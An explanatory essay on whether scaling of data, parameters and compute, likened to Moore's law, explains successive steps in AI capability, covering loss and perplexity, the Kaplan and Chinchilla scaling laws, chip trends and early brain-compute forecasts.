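# Moore's Law-Style Scaling as an Explanation of Successive Steps in AI Capability

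## The claim that AI advances by getting bigger and faster

The scaling explanation is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) advances from one level of capability to the next because developers keep building bigger models and training them on more data with more and faster computers. People often compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computers improved for decades as chips held more transistors, and according to the scaling explanation, AI systems improve for much the same reason.

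In *Scaling up* (Our World in Data, 2025), Veronika Samborska wrote that much of the recent improvement in AI came simply from scaling up existing systems, and that bigger systems often do better "even without substantial changes to the algorithms". She also credited size with new abilities, such as three-digit addition, which language models struggled with at first but did easily once they passed a certain size. In its strongest form, the claim is that developers can reach the next level of capability, including new abilities, by scaling up the same methods.

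The claim is appealing partly because data, model size and computation are much easier to measure than good ideas. According to Samborska, who draws on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, training datasets have doubled about every nine to ten months since 2010, model sizes about every year, and the computation used to train each model about every six months.

Steps that otherwise have little in common also seem to fall on a single curve. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published such a curve for the company's GPT models. It shows each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to resolve open problems in mathematics.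 Pachocki wrote that loss alone largely describes this whole range of abilities.

Better methods lower loss just as bigger models do, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Pachocki attributed the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and compute investments, but did not say how much each contributed.

### What counts as a step

A step is a change from one recognised level of capability to the next, so what counts as a step depends on who recognises the levels and how. Version numbers are the crudest guide. For about half a decade up to late 2024, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each major model was trained on orders of magnitude more data than its predecessor, so version numbers rose with scale. But companies choose their own numbers. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the journalist Timothy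 B. Lee argued that it was really GPT-5 (Lee, 2025, *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*). Version numbers also can't be compared across companies. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 scored a little below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to define levels of AI capability that do not depend on product names. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most cognitive work.

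| Level | Required performance | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers |
| 4 Exceptional (earlier "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
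| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A general AI system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level overall. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Level 1 overall, though it was already at Level 2 for short essays and simple coding. Because the levels divide a continuous scale, reaching a new one is no evidence of a sudden change. A system gains a level by moving from the 49th percentile to the 50th, but not by making the much larger improvement from the 51st to the 89th.

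OpenAI's five-tier scale, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, has a tier for AI that does the work of an organisation, which DeepMind's list lacks. DeepMind has moved some way from using a single scale. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed profiles over ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, each scored against a sample of adults. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. More scale might improve nine faculties and leave the tenth unchanged, and a single curve would hide that.

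The largest step under discussion is from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, defines AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2 in the table. Its ASI is well above Level 5 and must outperform large groups of experts. For example, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

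### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Most of its parameters are these strengths, and "model size" means the number of parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-2 (2019) was trained on about 4 billion tokens and GPT-4 (2023) on almost 13 trillion.

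Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of scaling in particle physics, uses the standard rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model of 2.44 billion parameters on 7.1 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 2.44 billion × 7.1 billion, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training run in Samborska's data took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take one high-end graphics card about 45,000 years.

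"Bigger" and "faster" both contribute to compute, but better chips account for only part of its growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year as hardware improves, which is the only part of the growth that resembles Moore's law. They estimate that spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that better methods cut the calculation needed for the same performance by a factor of 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, the three factors make effective compute grow about tenfold a year.

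An explanation that credits "more scale" has to specify which kind, because developers use compute at different stages of a model's life. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of data, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve those predictions, producing a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the procedure rewards the good ones. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers, including any long reasoning it writes out first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

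Loss is the average surprise of a model at the next token of text it has not seen. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, take its natural logarithm and change the sign. Then average:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model reads "Snow is white" as three tokens. It gives "Snow" a probability of 0.02 as the opening word, "is" a probability of 0.5 after "Snow", and "white" a probability of 0.8 after "Snow is". The surprises are 3.91, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average, 1.61, is the loss. The loss is also called log-perplexity because perplexity is the exponential of this average, as *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) sets out. The perplexity here is 5, so by the interpretation in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language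 Models* (2026), the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's figures can be converted the same way. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, 0.91 among 2.5, and 0.76 among 2.1. The losses are low partly because Pachocki measured them on OpenAI's internal codebase, and code is repetitive. The differences between them look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. An average also hides which words were hard to predict. In the snow example, four fifths of the surprise came from the first word. A model can also be confident and wrong.

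### Three readings of the claim

The claim that scale explains a step in AI capability may mean any of three things. The predictive reading is that an observer could have forecast the step from the trend in scale. The causal reading is that the step would not have happened without more scale. The sufficiency reading is that more scale would have produced the step with no change in method. Each reading has its own test, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

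One can test the predictive reading by extrapolating from data that predates a step and comparing the forecast with the actual result. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) provides a small, clear example, using models whose units transmit discrete pulses, as nerve cells do. The researchers trained models at four compute budgets, fitted a line to the best loss at each, and then trained one model with ten times the compute of the largest budget. The extrapolated loss was 2.74, and the measured loss was 2.76.

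That is a good forecast of loss, but a step is a change in capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites one finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, and another that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. So loss may determine what a model can do without anyone knowing beforehand what that will be. Pachocki conceded that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. From the curve, he expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

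To test whether extra scale caused a step in capability, researchers can train a model with all the new methods at the old size and on the old budget. If the step still occurs, it did not need the extra scale. A curve cannot replace this experiment. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, his reply to Pachocki, where he noted that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but that nearly everything at an AI company improves over time. He also noticed that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

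If he is right, better pretraining did not cause those steps. Scale in some other form might still have caused them, because post-training and long reasoning also use compute. There is also some doubt about the graph, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that alone can shift the numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

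The test of the sufficiency reading is to hold the method fixed and add scale. The spiking models pass this test as far as loss goes, since the researchers changed only the size of the run. At the frontier, most of the evidence is indirect, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a company with that money has little reason to spend it on an outdated method.

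Growth in scale can predict AI progress without being enough to produce it. If we record a girl's height and reading ability every year from six to ten, the trend in her height will forecast her reading at eleven fairly well. But if her lessons had stopped at six and she had grown just the same, she would still read like a six-year-old at eleven. Height predicted her reading because she was also being taught as she grew. AI methods have likewise improved year by year as models have grown.

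Scale can also be necessary without being enough. In Pachocki's history of reasoning models, GPT-4 was good enough at prediction to make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before answering. This led OpenAI to train for the skill directly, which produced modern reasoning models. If this account is right, the advance required both a strong base model and a new method.

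### What "qualitative" can mean

People who doubt the scaling explanation often say that the big steps were qualitative changes that scaling could not produce. The word "qualitative" covers at least three different events.

The most common kind of step is a task going from failed to solved, as with three-digit addition. Willison (2026) described another example that January. He felt that with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and that many harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable. The small quantitative gain he describes is compatible with a qualitative change in what the models can do.

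A test score may not reveal a new mechanism inside a model. One model might have memorised many sums while another carries digits from column to column, and the two could score the same on a short test. DeepMind's level schemes cannot capture this difference because Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues deliberately rate what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Researchers have to look inside the model to find this kind of change.

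Other changes are in how people build or use the systems, such as chain-of-thought reasoning and the move from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without changing the base model's loss, so this kind of change can be missing from his curve. Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. They say greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users decide whether to use them.

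Genewein and colleagues list "whether sufficient gains in quantity lead to qualitative leaps" as a large open question for scaling. The answer may depend on what "qualitative" means. If it means solving tasks that earlier systems failed, the answer is yes in some cases, because a steadily rising score becomes a pass when it crosses a set mark. If it means a change in internal mechanisms, test scores alone cannot settle the question. If it means a new way of building or using a system, people still have to think of the new design, though more scale may make it workable.

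## What kind of regularity Moore's law is

Moore's law began as a claim about how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. But each extra component also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip, and past some number the waste outweighs the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and extrapolated it to 65,000 by 1975.

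Moore drew his line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reports that he later said he had only wanted to get across that the technology had a future. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* recounts that Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, first called the trend a law.

The yearly doubling held for the decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, predicted that it would slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980. He had also changed what he was counting: the 1975 curve follows the most complex chips on sale, whatever they cost per component. (The eighteen months that people often quote comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating performance.)

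Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which of these quantities one means. Transistors per chip kept growing, but the cost per transistor, according to industry figures that Asterisk magazine published in 2023, stopped falling around 2011 and then rose. By those figures, the 1965 version of the law ended before the current AI boom began.

### Smaller transistors were also faster

Computers got faster as well as denser because of a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion, each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on the chip. Each can also switch about 1.4 times as often, because signals have a shorter distance to travel.

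The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage, and how often it switches. From one generation to the next, these change by factors of 0.7, 0.49 and 1.4, which multiply to about a half. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat per square millimetre as before. So for about three decades, each new generation of chips ran existing programs faster without any work from programmers.

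This ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch, and at very low voltages it leaks current even when it is off. Once designers could no longer lower the voltage much, faster switching meant a hotter chip. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, has been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk. Efficiency gains slowed too. Under Dennard's rule, each generation would nearly triple the amount of calculation done per unit of energy. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which drew on more than 4,000 processors, found that graphics chips took three to four years to double that amount.

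Chip makers kept adding transistors and used them to build more processing units. The extra units speed up a program only if it can split its work into pieces that run at the same time. Neural networks can do this unusually well because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. AI therefore moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of small calculations in parallel, and it kept gaining from new hardware after many other programs no longer did.

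### One curve, many inventions

The best evidence on what produced the curve is Moore's own 1975 breakdown of the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into each unit of area. Together these give a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called "cleverness", meaning better circuit and device designs that wasted less space on wiring and insulation. Larger chips accounted for about 4 of the 16 doublings, finer lines for 5, and cleverness for nearly 7.

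The split also led Moore to predict that the curve would bend. He expected chip area and line width to go on improving as before. But the newest memory chips already wasted almost no space, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. A forecaster who had only the overall line, which had been straight for sixteen years, would have extended it at the old slope.

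The later part of the curve depended on inventions that Moore could not have listed in 1975. By the mid-2000s, for example, the insulating layer inside a transistor was only a few atoms thick and leaked too much current. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a different material that could be thicker and still work. A few years later the flat transistor had also become too leaky, so Intel raised the channel into a vertical fin, with the control electrode wrapped around three sides. Engineers could tell from the curve when they would need an improvement, but they had to work out for themselves what it would be.

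From the early 1990s the industry published a joint roadmap with explicit dates, setting out what each coming generation of chips would require, including problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. A new generation needs new light sources, chemicals, design software and factories at the same time, and no supplier wants to pay for its part years before the others are ready. With a shared schedule, suppliers knew when to have their parts ready, and chip makers knew what their rivals were aiming at. Asterisk describes the body behind the current version as the industry's organisation for "predicting and planning" progress, and in a roadmap the two are hard to distinguish. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" that companies could rely on, but points out that Moore revised the law after ten years.

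Coordination alone would not have sustained Moore's law. The industry wanted faster clocks as badly as it wanted more transistors, but Intel had to cancel its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004.

Keeping the schedule also took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling grew more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher fell by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, gives the decline as about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves productivity every ten years.

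Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and *Must-Read* sees no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. This is a fair point about what to count as output, but the line still stayed straight because companies kept hiring.

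Moore's law differs from a law of nature in that the doubling would have stopped if companies had stopped paying for it. The curve was a good guide to how many transistors a chip would have in ten years, but not to which inventions would put them there, even though the doubling depended on those inventions. AI's scaling curves might likewise be smooth trends produced by a changing set of methods.

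### Dating human-level AI from chip trends

Well before language models, some researchers used the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match people. They estimated how much calculation the human brain does, then extended the hardware trend to find the year when a computer at some stated price would do as much.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, which he thought engineers could already imitate. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large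 as the retina, so he concluded that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

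The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, which is fewer than eight doublings. If hardware doubles every 1.7 years, that shifts the date by only about thirteen years. Because growth is exponential, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power has a modest effect on the forecast year, and this made the forecasts look more reliable than they were.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies the number of calculations by the number of bits in each. At that rate, $1,000 bought nearly 10¹⁴ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. Moravec's hardware arrived about when he said it would, if we treat his instructions as roughly comparable with today's calculations and ignore the cost of the rest of the computer. The hardware was still short of Kurzweil's figure by a factor of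 100 to 200, depending on whether we adjust his $1,000 for inflation.

The forecasts of what machines would do are harder to score. Both men expected machines of roughly human ability within a few decades, when many people thought this absurd, and fluent conversation did arrive in the early 2020s. The details went less well. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation by 2009. Moravec, in his book *Robot* (1999), expected robots to climb through the intelligence of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey, at about a decade per stage, before reaching ours around 2040. AI systems went on to write essays and solve mathematical problems while robots were still struggling with housework. (Moravec had himself observed in 1988 that machines find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.)

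A bigger gap in the method is that a brain estimate measures the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would have needed more than 6,000 years to do this. GPT-4 existed in 2023 because OpenAI could pay for a very large number of chips at once, which no trend in how much computation $1,000 buys would have revealed.

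Moravec recognized that money mattered. By his account, the computers that ran typical AI programs stayed at around a million instructions per second from the 1960s until about 1990, even though Moore's law held throughout, because laboratories moved to cheaper machines about as fast as chips improved.

### How much of AI's compute growth is Moore's law

Spending on compute has risen since 2010. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar and 2.5 for spending. At those rates, physical compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, before any gains from better algorithms.

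Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth in compute are calculated using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Better hardware accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 3.75, or 31%, of the logarithmic growth, and spending accounts for the other 69%. Over ten years at these rates, hardware alone would multiply compute by about 58 and spending alone by about 9,500.

Moore's law in the strict sense is much slower than the growth in training compute. Doubling every two years gives 5 doublings in a decade, or a 32-fold increase. Training compute growing at 4 times a year doubles 20 times in the same period, which is about a million-fold increase.

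The latest measurements lower the hardware share somewhat. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, the cost of training by 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by 1.49 a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew slightly more slowly, at 41% a year.

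| Source of the figures | Compute per dollar, growth per year | Compute, growth per year | Share from better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5× | 3.75× | 31% |
| Epoch AI | 1.49× | 5× | 25% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, with Epoch AI's 5× | 1.41× | 5× | 21% |

These shares are approximate. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year for the gain in performance per dollar, and that uncertainty alone means its share could be anywhere from about 19% to 31%. The gain was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

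A gain of 41% a year equals a doubling every two years, but this match doesn't show that the hardware share is Moore's law. If the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, cheaper transistors can't explain why a dollar buys more AI computation now than it did then. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the progress to changes in chip design. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which are smaller and faster than 32-bit ones. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. It also made its chips larger and, from 2024, joined two into one. With these changes, 16-bit performance per chip grew 62% a year, well above the rate of Moore's law, but prices rose about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew more slowly.

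Moore's 1975 exercise can be repeated for AI chips, and it is useful for the same reason. Nvidia advertises a thousandfold gain in AI computing from 2016 to 2024, a trend known as Huang's law after its chief executive. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the 2024 figure is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so this change accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in the calculation are zero. The remaining gain of about 130-fold is still large, but 4-bit numbers leave little room for further halving. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even their own, lower growth rates will last, because lower precision and joined chips are short-term solutions.

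Most of the growth in training compute came from using more chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of it to the number of chips alone, and closer to half for the five largest models. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that one of the largest clusters of 2016 had 800 GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 in 2024. Training runs have also grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, a figure that includes running models for customers as well as training them. That is about a 90-fold increase, in a period when chip performance per dollar grew a little over threefold.

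The resulting trend has been fairly steady, and anyone could have used it to forecast. Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by projecting from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4. Growth rates fitted only to models from before GPT-3 ranged from about 3 to 7 times a year. At those rates, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between 0.7 and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵. A tenfold range is not very precise, but an observer in 2020 could have used it to predict that a model far larger than GPT-3 was coming.

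The same study found that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4 per year. One of its tentative explanations is that researchers had until then been running experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed. When they saw that larger networks worked better, they quickly scaled up to that limit, and then had to build dedicated clusters to go further. If so, part of the early growth came from researchers deciding that larger experiments were worth paying for.

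Forecasts that treat the chip as the limit have tended to overlook the growth that comes from buying more chips. In 2023 Asterisk considered a scenario in which training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, because memory speeds had grown far more slowly than calculation speeds. The premise about memory was correct. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rate at which Nvidia's chips can fetch data doubles every 3.4 years, against 1.4 years for 16-bit calculation. But each added chip brings its own memory, and companies bought a great many chips. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 two years earlier.

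## Model size: what scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its number of parameters, its amount of training data or its training compute. Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, plot their final losses against size, data or compute, fit a curve, and extend it to models that nobody has built yet. Developers use scaling laws mainly for planning, because they can usually afford only one full-size training run and must choose the model's dimensions before it starts. The AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data.

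Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with transformers, the standard design for language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss depended on its size like this:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

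Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law, so doubling the parameters always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^−0.076 or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Loss also followed power laws in data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and the line for compute stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude.

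The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers and one with 48 narrower layers had losses within 3% of each other. This was strong evidence for the view that AI advances by getting bigger, though every model compared was a transformer.

### Bigger models or more data

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and over the next two years other companies built models up to three times as large and trained them on about the same amount of text.

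Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the full budget. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models had too little capacity and very large ones had seen too little text. The best sizes across the nine budgets showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten), trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

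They then extended the line to nearly 200 times their largest compute budget, matching the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The line implied that Gopher should have been about a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. They trained that model and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Part of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), but the gain was large and appeared on most other tests too.

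A model a quarter of the size had won with the same compute, so "bigger models" cannot by itself explain the improvement. After Chinchilla, parameter counts became an even worse guide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares how much text several models read for each parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
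| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Meta deliberately trained the small Llama models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's compute-optimal ratio. Training a larger model to the same performance would have taken less compute, but a company with many users saves more by running a smaller model than the extra training costs.

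Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

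Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. When Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula and recounted parameters in Kaplan's way over Kaplan's range of sizes, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models. Counting every parameter in these runs gave an exponent of 0.49, close to Chinchilla's, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference.

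Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because this made the trend lines cleaner. The lines fit small models well, but they led the industry to spend two years building large models with too many parameters for their training data.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

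L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will write next. A / N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

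Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, the usual estimate of six FLOP for each of N parameters on each of D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues count two of the six for processing the token (one multiplication and one addition) and four for computing how to adjust the parameter.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion:

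- N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083.
- D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163.
- The loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With ten times as much compute, split equally between model size and data, the model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term would shrink to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, for a predicted loss of 1.86. The largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so the predicted losses for Chinchilla and for this larger model are both extrapolations.

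The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

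They traced the difference to two mistakes. The paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number met the program's test for convergence. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. The paper's margin of error had been a clue, because it was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

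| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The correction left the 2022 paper's main finding intact. It also resolved an inconsistency in the paper. The faulty constants implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

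The correction matters more for how much room is left. By the published constants, Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor, and by the corrected ones only 0.16. Kaplan's formula has no floor at all, although the authors knew that loss "must flatten out eventually". As *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out, the two laws behave alike over a certain range and very differently beyond it. (The floor also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the losses below 1 that OpenAI reports on its own code don't contradict it.)

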